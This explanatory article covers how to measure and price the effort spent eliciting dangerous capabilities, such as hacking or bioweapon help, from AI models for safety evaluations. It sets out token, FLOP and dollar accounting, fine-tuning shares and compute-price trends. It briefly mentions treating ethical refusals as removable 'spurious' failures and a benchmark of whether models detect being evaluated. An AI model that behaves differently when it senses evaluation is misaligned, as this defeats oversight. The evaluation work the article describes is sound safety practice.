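# Dollar cost and training-compute equivalents as measures of AI elicitation effort

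## What elicitation effort consists of and why it is hard to add up

Elicitation is the work people do to make an AI model show what it can do. A large language model gets most of its general ability from pretraining, a long and expensive computation in which it learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Its performance on a particular task also depends heavily on the wording of the instructions, the tools it can use, the number of attempts it gets, and any further training on examples of the task. Developers and outside evaluators work on all of these when they test a model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, because a person who wanted to misuse the model would do the same.

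*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, describes the usual techniques. Evaluators write prompts that push the model to plan or to split a task into parts. They connect it to a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet. They let it generate several answers and keep the best, or have several copies of it criticize each other's work. Often they build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure for working. Elicitation effort is the engineers' time and computing that all of this uses, and the amount of computing can be large.

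### Why a low score can mean little effort

A model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with its ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has written guidelines for distinguishing these failures from real ones. The evaluator first does basic elicitation on a set of practice tasks, then reads through the remaining failures. A failure is "spurious" if a small fix removes it on almost any task. For example, a bug may have cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds or submitted an answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left. The evaluator fixes these failures and reruns the task, or counts the run as a success. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. The evaluator lets it stand after a good-faith attempt to remove it on the practice tasks.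 METR offers the scheme as informed guesswork and had not yet run a full evaluation with it when it wrote the guidelines.

Cutting a run short produces the same sort of error. Models read and write text in tokens, chunks about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one, and evaluators usually stop a run after a set number of tokens. The Last Ones is a simulated network for practicing cyberattacks that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens. AISI also measured how long hacking tasks can be, in skilled human time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For one recent model, that length rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the limit went from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, with no change to the model.

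Not every low score is suspect. AISI treats a result as only a lower bound if the score is still rising when the budget runs out. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues raised the budget on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, from a typical 16,000 tokens to 10 million, and the score rose by only about 0.3 points. A flat curve makes low ability a better explanation, though they caution that a different scaffold might still raise the score. Whether or not the curve is flat, readers need to know what the testers tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, calls a capability claim without those details "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

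### FLOP and pretraining compute

Researchers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, so a FLOP count measures the amount of arithmetic, regardless of how fast the machine did it. Pretraining compute is the number of FLOP in a model's initial large training run. According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

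Tokens convert into FLOP if you know the size of the model. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made this calculation for Toolformer, a model with about six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Its developers fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on a much smaller and more specific dataset, to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. The fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps, each with 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 262 million tokens in total. At six operations per parameter per token, that is roughly 10^19 FLOP. Pretraining the underlying model had taken 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, so the fine-tuning added less than 0.1%.

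Performance tends to rise with the logarithm of pretraining compute, so each tenfold increase in compute brings a roughly equal gain. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP takes 9 × 10^24 extra operations, and the next gain of the same size takes 9 × 10^25. Individual tests depart from this trend, if only because no score can pass 100%, but Davidson and colleagues find it strong enough to treat training compute as a good proxy for general capability. The relationship also appears when testers vary how long the model may work. In the data behind *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), models with more training compute score higher at any budget for running them.

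### The four inputs

Engineer time is measured in hours or weeks spent writing prompts, building tools, reading transcripts of failed runs and looking for bugs. An hour from someone who has built twenty scaffolds is not equivalent to an hour from a beginner, and few evaluators report the hours worked by either. Davidson and colleagues left human labor out of their cost estimates.

Inference is the computing used to run the model, and its natural unit is the token. A token count doesn't show whether the tokens went into one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget across separate attempts worked best on question-and-answer tests and worst on tasks where the model works inside a persistent environment, such as a software project. Counts also differ in which tokens they include. Some published limits cover only the model's output, while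 McFadyen and colleagues count input, output and hidden reasoning.

The compute used for fine-tuning is measured in FLOP or in hours on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computing. Fine-tuning often needs labor as well. For its strongest agent in 2024, METR fine-tuned a second model to rate possible actions, using 8,947 human ratings as training data. Access matters too. METR could fine-tune only through the interface that OpenAI, the model's developer, offers to customers, a limit that more FLOP would not have removed. METR suspected that full access to the model's weights would have given substantially stronger results.

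Experiment compute is the compute evaluators use to find out which prompt, tool or training recipe works. It is measured in tokens or GPU-hours, depending on the experiment, and is easy to overlook because most of it can't be seen in the final agent. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a scaffold on 50 practice tasks, with three runs per task and up to 500,000 tokens per run. The team would use 3,000 runs and up to 1.5 billion tokens to choose one version and discard the other 19.

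### Costs that come once and costs that come with every run

Engineer time, fine-tuning and experiments are mostly development costs, which the team incurs once, however many runs use the result. Inference costs recur with every run. If F is the development cost, c the cost of one run and n the number of runs, the total is F + n × c, with F and c in the same unit.

Some techniques put nearly everything into F and others nearly everything into c. These are some of the estimates that Davidson and colleagues made from published papers:

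| Technique | One-time compute, as a share of pretraining | Inference per run, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | about 0.1% | 1× |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science text | about 10% | 1× |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | none | 10× |
| An agent scaffold (LATS) on a programming test | none | about 80× |
| A second model that rates 100 candidate answers | about 0.05% | 200× |

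Which column matters depends on the purpose. If an evaluator wants to show once that a model can do something dangerous, a 200-fold rise in inference on a single problem is usually trivial compared with the compute used for any training. For a company with millions of users, the same rise is prohibitive. For example, a technique that uses 10^19 FLOP once and a technique that adds 10^15 FLOP to every run use the same total compute at 10,000 runs. A statement of elicitation effort therefore needs to include the number of runs, n, or at least specify whether it covers the development, the runs or both.

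### Spending, share and gain

People use "effort" loosely for three different quantities. The first is the resources spent, measured in hours, tokens and FLOP. The second is the share of pretraining compute, which is the part of those resources that can be expressed in FLOP, divided by the compute of the original training run. The third is the resulting improvement in what the model can do.

Two hypothetical teams work on the same model, which took 10^25 FLOP to pretrain and scores 20% on a hacking test. Each team has one engineer for four weeks and uses 10^21 FLOP on fine-tuning and trial runs, or 0.01% of pretraining compute. The first engineer notices that the scaffold cuts off long error messages and fixes it, which raises the score to 45%. The second builds a procedure in which three copies of the model debate every step, which raises the score to 24%. Both teams spent the same amount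 and used the same share of pretraining compute, but one gained 25 points and the other gained 4. If they had done the same work on a model with a tenth of the pretraining compute, the share would have been ten times larger for the same spending.

METR (2024) ran a series of agents on 195 tasks of moderate difficulty. With the simplest scaffold, GPT-4 solved about 5% of them before fine-tuning and about 30% after OpenAI's fine-tuning. METR then put "nontrivial effort" into adding better tools, better prompts and a model that rated actions. This raised the score to 38%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what its 25-point gain cost, so we can't tell who spent more. The results do suggest that whoever works on a model first gets the easy gains, and METR tentatively concludes that dramatic improvement is hard once somebody has competently fine-tuned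 a model to act as an agent. Scaffolding can also lower performance. Two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a LangChain one, did noticeably worse than METR's plain scaffold with the same model.

Dollar cost measures spending on elicitation, while compute-equivalent gain measures the resulting improvement as the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match it. The two can change independently, so readers can't work out one from the other.

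### What a common unit is for

One reason to want a single number is to compare two evaluations. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) collects what eight developers say about their methods. Anthropic reports results over five attempts on a virology test, OpenAI reports twelve attempts on hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind gives some budgets as 43 runs of 45 minutes and others as 16 runs of two hours. Both Google DeepMind budgets total about 32 hours, but an agent that needs 90 minutes to finish will fail every 45-minute run. The entry for the other five developers' methods is "Not Mentioned". McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate the token equivalents of published limits, putting 250 turns on one programming benchmark at about 16 million tokens and 3.3 hours on another at about 7.3 million.

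Even with perfect reporting, two teams' effort can be hard to rank, because one may have put in many weeks of engineering and few tokens, and the other the reverse. Ranking them requires adding the inputs in a single unit to which hours, tokens and FLOP can all be converted. METR faced this problem when it set out to compare the budgets of AI agents and human researchers. According to The Decoder, the comparison involves human labor, compute for experiments and the cost of running the AI, which are very different kinds of cost.

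For safety, the most important comparison is between an evaluator and a potential misuser. Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, must at least match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors relevant to each risk. The Code separately requires adequate compute, staffing and engineering budgets, and says that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, but it gives no way to compare these with the resources a misuser could gather. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) identifies a similar gap in one company's policy. The company commits to scaling its elicitation to the resources of the relevant misusers, and the raters ask it to specify those resources and how much compute goes into fine-tuning. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes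 misusers by six attributes, with money, technical skill and time horizon on separate scales. This suits the problem well because a group with $40,000 and no programmer cannot do what a skilled programmer with six free months can.

An evaluator tests a model now, but a misuser may act a year or two later, using weights that anyone can still download. Their efforts can be compared only if the unit of measurement keeps its value over that time or changes in a way that can be corrected for. AISI points out that as the cost per token falls, more people can afford to elicit abilities that were once too expensive.

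Evaluators also want to know when to stop. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", past which more compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. A common unit could show when more work or more tokens would add little across a whole set of tests, provided that it means the same thing on each of them. Tokens do not meet this condition. McFadyen and colleagues found that a tenfold larger token budget added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though they used only 12 problems and models differed widely. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger added almost nothing. Fine-tuning compute does not meet the condition either. Davidson and colleagues put the fine-tuning compute for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early model for following instructions, at about 0.31% of pretraining compute. That fine-tuning produced a very large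 gain at following instructions and none on many other language benchmarks.

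## Counting effort in dollars

Hours, tokens and GPU time all have prices, so money is the most obvious common unit for them. To count elicitation effort in dollars, an evaluator multiplies each quantity by its price and adds up the results:

cost = (hours × loaded wage) + (tokens × token price) + (GPU-hours × rental rate) + other experiment costs

The loaded wage is what an hour of an engineer's work costs the employer, including taxes, benefits and overhead. Other experiment costs include experts' fees for grading answers and the ordinary servers that run an agent's tools.

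Suppose two engineers work on a model for six 40-hour weeks. They run the agent 4,000 times and fine-tune the model on rented GPUs. All the figures here are illustrative, and other costs are zero:

| Input | Quantity | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer time | 480 hours | $150 an hour | $72,000 |
| Inference | 4,000 runs | $10 a run | $40,000 |
| Fine-tuning | 3,000 GPU-hours | $3 an hour | $9,000 |
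| Total | | | $121,000 |

A higher dollar total doesn't guarantee a better score. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a test of 300 web-browsing tasks in which one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%.

### The price of an hour

Engineer time makes up 60% of the $121,000 and is priced at an assumed wage. At $100 an hour the total falls to $97,000, and at $250 it rises to $169,000. Gui (2026), in *From Efficiency to Sufficiency*, addresses the same problem in automated essay scoring, where software grades essays and people check some of the grades. Gui's formula adds a program's cash spending to its labor cost, which is each role's hours multiplied by that role's loaded wage. Because researchers often can't get loaded wages, Gui recommends reporting labor both in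 hours, which can be compared across institutions that pay differently, and in dollars at a low, a middle and a high wage, all labeled as assumptions. A conclusion that reverses within that range depends on the assumed wage.

Gui also warns against counting the same labor twice. If a team pays a contractor a fixed fee to build a scaffold, the fee already covers the contractor's hours.

Many published accounts leave out labor. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a study in which six language models play a guessing game, lists about $431 of spending on models, which it notes is less than the cost of one day of a researcher's time at commercial rates. Designing and running the study surely took more than a day, so the list omits its largest cost, labor.

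### List price or price paid

A provider's list price is the price it advertises, but discounts, credits or a special contract can lower what a customer pays. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice they are being evaluated, estimated its costs at list price and again with the 50% discount that providers give on requests sent in batches. Only the requests to Anthropic's models were batched, and the actual cost, $2,627, fell between the two estimates.

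A bill can also exceed the estimate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which compares models that grade answers, a DeepSeek model cost 1.36 times the researchers' estimate on one dataset and 1.23 times on another.

GPU time has no single list price. *AIProver* (2026), which describes an agent that turns mathematical research into computer-checkable proofs, reports reserving 144 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips at a shared cluster that charges in its own service units. The paper converts this to $990.72 using Amazon's on-demand price of $6.88 an hour. *LongCapHarness* (Zhang and He, 2026) uses $3.85 an hour for the same type of chip, and Hugging Face uses $2.50. At those rates, the 144 hours would cost $554 and $360, respectively.

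The number of hours also depends on the counting convention. The *AIProver* figure covers the whole three-day reservation, whether or not the chips were busy. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) ran up to 30 tasks at once but counted each task's full running time, as if the task had the GPUs to itself. This makes tasks comparable, but the paper notes that the sum can exceed the hours the hardware actually ran.

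Free credits are the extreme case. If a cloud company donated the $40,000 of inference in the example, the team would pay $81,000 for the same work. List prices are therefore better for comparing effort, since anyone can look them up and they don't depend on sponsorship. Someone planning a budget needs the price paid instead. Either figure needs a date, because prices can change within months.

### Cached tokens

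At every step, an agent sends the model the whole conversation so far, so the model receives the same early tokens many times. Providers cache the results of processing the repeated part and typically charge about a tenth of the normal input price to reuse them. Cached tokens can make up most of the tokens in a long run.

Zhang and He's prices for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are $4 per million new input tokens, $0.40 per million cached tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A run with 500,000 new input tokens, 15 million cached tokens and 100,000 output tokens therefore costs $2 + $6 + $2 = $10, as in the example. Charging the cached tokens at the full input rate would raise the cost of a run to $64, and the cost of 4,000 runs from $40,000 to $256,000.

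*HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that speed up code, describes three conventions in use for cached tokens: counting them at a tenth of their number, in full, or not at all. The choice can reverse a comparison, as it does for the two systems compared in *Collaborative Principle Evolution via Evidence Transfer for Scientific Discovery* (2026), CoEvolve and PiEvo. On one task, CoEvolve used 7.5 million tokens and PiEvo 14.5 million, excluding cache reads. Including them, CoEvolve used 350.4 million and PiEvo 339.1 million. If cached tokens count for a tenth, CoEvolve is about 11% cheaper.

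When the provider's records don't show how many tokens came from the cache, *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) charges the full input price, which it acknowledges overstates the cost. Hidden reasoning can also distort the cost. *SaltBench* (2026), which measures how different working methods affect software written by agents, found that its pricing rule charged twice for the reasoning of Google's models, because Google's output count already includes it. It checked 36,510 requests and corrected the rule before using it.

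### Failed attempts, trial runs and borrowed tools

A run that crashes or that the team discards uses resources just like one that ends up in the results. The guessing-game study reports $363.15 for the 408 games it analyzes. It separately lists about $47 for games that the researcher discarded, $1 for an abandoned pilot and $20 for other pilots and debugging. These add 19% to the bill. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) puts the model calls behind its published results at about $200,000, not counting earlier, unreported experiments. A caching fault made some of the runs in that total more expensive than necessary.

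Suppose that 3,500 of the 4,000 runs in the example went into choosing prompts and scaffolds, and 500 made up the final evaluation. A team that reported only the final evaluation would give its cost as $5,000, about 4% of the real total. Reports on other kinds of testing often count costs this way. *PlaylistEval* (2026), for instance, gives $340.16 as the cost of scoring a set of video comparisons once with 17 models, and leaves out all further experiments. That is reasonable if the reader wants to know what it costs to repeat the test, but the same method would badly understate elicitation effort.

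The engineers may start from a public scaffold that took other people months to build, and pay nothing for it. Gui leaves shared investments like this out of the total unless there is a stated rule for dividing them among their users. When the total is compared with what a potential misuser would spend, it is right to count a public tool as free, since the misuser can download it too. But if a company reuses an in-house scaffold from its last evaluation and counts it as free, the figure will be too low, because an outsider would have to pay to build the scaffold. The report should therefore list the tools the team reused and whether they are public.

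### Two published accounts

Zhang and He compare the cost of building a scaffold with the cost of further training. Their system, LongCapHarness, helps small models answer questions about very long texts. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the scaffold and kept revising it against practice questions, and then the small models ran it on a separate test set. NExtLong and PolicyLong are earlier methods that train the small models on long texts instead, and RRSI is another method in which a model builds the scaffold. These are some of Zhang and He's estimates:

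| Work | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developing LongCapHarness | 814.11 million input and 3.35 million output tokens | $541.47 |
| Developing the RRSI scaffold | 52.42 million input and 3.87 million output tokens | $331.56 |
| Training with NExtLong | 960 GPU-hours | $3,696.00 |
| Training with PolicyLong | about 483 GPU-hours | $1,858.82 |
| Running LongCapHarness on the test set with Llama3-8B | 408.00 million input and 1.87 million output tokens | $8.23 |
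| Running LongCapHarness on the test set with Qwen2.5-3B | 535.08 million input and 2.34 million output tokens | $53.74 |

Zhang and He conclude that developing their scaffold cost less than half as much as either training method. That conclusion depends on the discount for cached tokens. If all 814 million input tokens had cost the full $4 per million, development would have cost about $3,320, well above the PolicyLong estimate. Any customer can get the discount, so the conclusion holds at list prices, but a reader who looked only at token counts would not expect it.

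The table's rows also count different costs. The development rows include the search for a working scaffold, but the NExtLong row includes only the training setup that its developers reported, not the experiments that led to it. Including those experiments would make LongCapHarness compare even more favorably. However, no row includes engineer time. Two days of one engineer's work at $150 an hour would cost $2,400, more than four times the whole development bill.

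Running costs in dollars can be a poor measure of computation. Qwen2.5-3B has fewer than half as many parameters as Llama3-8B and needs less arithmetic per token, yet it cost 6.5 times as much to run, mainly because the price Zhang and He found for a similar model was five times higher per token. The table also doesn't show what the money achieved. RRSI cost 61% as much to develop as LongCapHarness, but Llama3-8B averaged 39.67 points with RRSI and 79.32 with LongCapHarness.

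*Compile-Gated Lean Proof Refactoring with Enterprise Agent Practices* (Cheng, 2026) gives a much more detailed account of a single project, an entry in a competition to improve existing proofs written in Lean, a language for mathematics that a computer can check. The rules allow $3 of model use per proof at list prices, including retries and discarded attempts. Cheng's final run made 24,210 model calls for 60 proofs and cost $166.33 at list price. The actual bill was 99% of that, so the choice between list price and price paid hardly matters here. Two earlier full runs cost $167.95 and $166.18. Cheng counts the cost of ordinary processors as zero, although the final run kept a 64-processor machine busy for 17 hours.

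The cost of development depends on how it is counted. Cheng held extra research sessions on five of the problems, without the $3 limit, to learn general rules for rewriting proofs. These sessions cost about $462 at list price, nearly three times as much as the final run. Cheng paid $234.07 of that by card, and free cloud credits and a subscription covered part of the project's development. None of the $462 counted toward the competition's limit, because the sessions produced rules and not the submitted proofs. Cheng reports both dollar figures and explains why the limit didn't apply, so readers can choose the measure that fits their question.

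### A total or a list

Some researchers object to adding the parts at all. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) test models on business tasks such as converting databases from one format to another, and record separately what they spend on the model under test, the model that grades it, and the agents that plan the tests. They define the cost of a measurement as a vector (a list) of these three amounts, "never its sum". In one experiment, converting 1,802 files cost about $1.20 and grading the results about $3. A reader who saw only the total of roughly $4 might think the model was more than three times as expensive to use as it was.

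For elicitation, the bigger problem is that a dollar total doesn't show how the money was divided. Gui points out that a program can buy more computing as its workload grows, but can add skilled people only as fast as it can recruit and train them. A second team could spend the same $121,000 as the team in the example, but on 80 engineer-hours ($12,000), 10,000 runs ($100,000) and 3,000 GPU-hours ($9,000). Treating the two as equal effort assumes that 400 engineer-hours are worth the same as 6,000 more runs, and the only basis for this is that they cost the same.

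The usual reply is that a total does no harm if the quantities and prices appear next to it. Grynets and colleagues accept something close to this. They add up their three kinds of spending, label the sum as the cost of the experiment, and divide it by the 108 conversions that matched the original database's behavior, getting three or four cents per correct conversion. *MMLA* (2026), a proposal for a learning system, is stricter. It lists fifteen kinds of cost, from tokens to energy, and permits a single figure only if the researchers fixed the weights in advance, so that they can't choose weights that favor their own method after seeing the results.

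Publishing the hours and runs solves part of the problem, because readers can then recalculate the two teams' totals at other wages. The first team's total is lower than the second's at $100 an hour ($97,000 against $117,000) but higher at $250 ($169,000 against $129,000). The ranking depends on the wage, which readers could not tell from two identical totals alone.

However, the published quantities are often not detailed enough to recompute the cost. Zhang and He report more than most researchers, but readers can't reproduce their $541.47 because the paper combines new and cached input in one number. For RRSI, the published token counts come to only $287 at the highest listed rates, so the reported $331.56 must include some other charge, perhaps for very long requests or for storing tokens in the cache. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* gives no dollar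 figure for some experiments because the software saved input and output tokens as a single count. Evaluators can price tokens later only if they record each kind separately from the beginning.

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting standard that covers most of what a reader would need. Its process items include how the evaluators calculated the cost, the amounts in tokens, dollars and time, what they included and left out, and how planned and actual resource use compare. Filling in the items is voluntary. Ghosh and colleagues examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the token limit. Full cost records are unlikely to be more common than full records of these settings.

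Even a complete record doesn't help when a rule uses only the total. If a policy required evaluators to spend at least $100,000 on elicitation, both $121,000 teams would meet it. So would a team with no engineers that ran a poor scaffold 12,100 times at $10 a run. To exclude that team, the policy would need a separate minimum for engineer time, so it would depend on the record as well as the total.

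## How falling compute prices change a dollar figure

Any dollar figure for elicitation uses the prices of a particular month. A year later the same work may cost far less, or slightly more, depending on which inputs have changed in price. Money turns into performance in two steps, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine in a formula for training a model:

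p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money invested in compute. The function f_h turns dollars into FLOP and depends on hardware price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys. The function f_a turns FLOP into performance, p, and depends on algorithmic efficiency, the performance a given number of operations produces.

Hardware and algorithms have both improved for years. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that GPUs doubled their operations per dollar about every two years, and that the compute needed to classify images with 93% accuracy halved every nine months. Over four years, these trends would make the same accuracy about 4 × 40 = 160 times cheaper. The actual cost of reaching 93% on ImageNet, a standard image collection, fell at least 200-fold, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. A given level of performance therefore costs less each year, and a fixed budget buys more performance.

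Running a model works the same way, except that a company selling access also adds a profit margin. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given score between April 2024 and November 2025. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the cost fell about 5.3-fold a year. Their estimates imply a factor of 1.4 from cheaper hardware, 3.2 from better algorithms and 1.2 from stronger competition among sellers. On competition mathematics, the cost fell 11.7-fold a year, with similar factors for hardware and algorithms but 2.5 for competition. These estimates are very uncertain, and the 90% interval for the GPQA decline runs from 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold a year.

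### Four prices that move differently

On October 1, 2026, the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand hourly rate for Nvidia's H100 GPU from $3.85 to $4.50 and for the newer B300 from $7.85 to $9.50, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, interprets the increase as a sign of a worsening GPU shortage. At the new H100 rate, Zhang and He's estimate for training with NExtLong rises from $3,696 to $4,320 for the same work.

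In mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour according to an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Six weeks later, the implied rental price of a B200 rose 4.7% in a week while that of a B300 fell 5.7% (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

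The price of a FLOP can fall while the price of a GPU-hour rises, because newer chips do more operations per hour. Nebius's new rate for a B200 is $8.50 an hour, 1.9 times its rate for an H100. According to Nvidia's specifications, the B200 does roughly 2.3 times as many operations per second as the H100 at the precision common in training, so a FLOP costs about a sixth less on the B200. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that, over the longer term, hardware of a given performance gets 30% cheaper each year. But a team that stayed on Nebius's H100s paid 17% more per FLOP in October than in September.

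The price of a token from a given model barely changes. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data where a company changed the price of an existing proprietary model. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) followed each model's posted price from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that prices fell by about 7% a year on average.

Larger reported drops in token prices come from comparing different models. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares the $60 that OpenAI charged for a million GPT-3 input tokens in 2020 with the $1 it charged for GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that token prices halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. Customers get these savings by switching to newer models, which an evaluator who has to test one particular model can't do.

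The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen fastest. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. By these estimates, the cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent a question.

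The price of reaching a given score does not help in valuing what a team spent. Running the same model 4,000 times takes the same amount of inference this year as next year, even if a newer model could reach the same score for a thirteenth of the money.

### Cheaper scores, dearer records

Rates of decline vary widely around the 13-fold average. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The rate varies even more with time, from 75-fold a year when models first reach a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. The cost of a dangerous ability that models have only just acquired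 is therefore probably still falling rapidly.

Method also affects the estimates. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that prices per token fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running the whole test and found a fall of only 5- to 10-fold a year. One reason for the difference is that recent models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a low price per token can go with a high price per answer. Gundlach and colleagues also studied a later period and included many more models.

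Meanwhile, the cost of running the record-holding model has risen 3- to 18-fold a year on the same tests. This can happen even while inference prices fall. If the price falls tenfold but the next improvement needs 100 times as much inference, setting a record costs ten times as much. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles. Gundlach and colleagues find that scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast when they held the cost of the test constant. The effect was much smaller on programming and mathematics.

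Training costs diverge in the same way. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, single runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. An evaluator who tests each new leading model should therefore plan for a rising budget, even as last year's capabilities become less expensive for a misuser to obtain.

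### The $121,000 example a year later

If inference in the earlier example becomes 13 times cheaper and other costs stay the same, its cost falls from $40,000 to about $3,100 and the total falls from $121,000 to about $84,000. Labor's share rises from about 60% to 86%. Roodman and Bye's 4.7-fold rate for older achievements would instead give a total of about $90,000 and a labor share of 80%, and their 75-fold rate would give about $82,000 and 88%. The exact rate matters little because labor and fine-tuning still cost $81,000.

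It matters much more whether the 13-fold rate applies at all. It assumes that the team can replace its model with a cheaper one that scores as well. The team may have to test the same model again, or test a new leading model, and then the inference bill is quite different:

| What the team does in the second year | Inference | Total | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the same score with the cheapest model | $3,100 | $84,100 | 86% |
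| Tests the same model, at token prices 7% lower | $37,300 | $118,300 | 61% |
| Tests a new leading model that costs 3 times as much to run | $120,000 | $201,000 | 36% |
| Tests a new leading model that costs 18 times as much to run | $720,000 | $801,000 | 9% |

The last two rows apply Gundlach and colleagues' range for benchmark costs to elicitation costs, which may behave differently. Every row also holds the other inputs fixed. A 17% rise in GPU rates would add about $1,500 to the fine-tuning bill, and wages may rise too. But engineers may need fewer hours if models do more of the work, as when Zhang and He had GPT-5.6 Sol write their scaffold. The team might also spend the savings on more runs, as many evaluators would prefer. With inference 13 times cheaper, the original $40,000 would buy 52,000 runs instead of 4,000.

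### Dated dollars, an index or a price list

Suppose an attack takes $50,000 of skilled labor and $350,000 of inference at September 2026 prices. An evaluator could truthfully write that "an attacker with $100,000 could not do this". If the cost of the inference falls 13-fold a year, the claim becomes false after about nine months. It becomes false after about five months if the cost falls 75-fold a year, and after about 15 months if it falls 4.7-fold. If the attack instead took $350,000 of labor and $50,000 of inference, cheaper inference alone would never make the claim false.

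The simplest remedy is to give the date of the prices, as in "at September 2026 prices, an attacker with $100,000 could not do this". The statement stays true, but a policymaker who reads it in 2028 won't learn what an attacker could do with $100,000 by then. To update it, the reader would need to know how much of the $100,000 was for labor and how much was for inference.

A price index provides a published rate for updating a dollar figure, but the rate depends on the kind of index. Zhu compares two kinds. A matched-model index follows the price of each existing model from month to month, and it gives the 7% fall. It misses most of the improvement, because a better model usually arrives as a new product at a price close to that of the model it surpasses. A hedonic index is designed to include this improvement by using a regression to estimate how price depends on capability and on the month.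 The effect of the month is then the change in price at constant capability. By this method, Zhu finds a fall of about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 10% to 59%. Nearly all of the fall came in steps when new models entered the market, and the index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026.

After one year, an attacker's $100,000 would buy as much as $107,000 did a year earlier by the matched-model index, about $167,000 by the hedonic index and $1.3 million by Roodman and Bye's rate. For the attack above, the claim would stay true for nearly four years at the hedonic rate, compared with nine months at Roodman and Bye's. The rates differ so much partly because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to reach a score, while Zhu's index tracks list prices per token across the whole market. A determined attacker looks for the cheapest way, so Roodman and Bye's rate is the more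 cautious choice for this claim.

Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task and couldn't establish that it had declined. The data for this estimate cover only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest at some level of performance in Epoch AI's data, too few to test Epoch AI's result.

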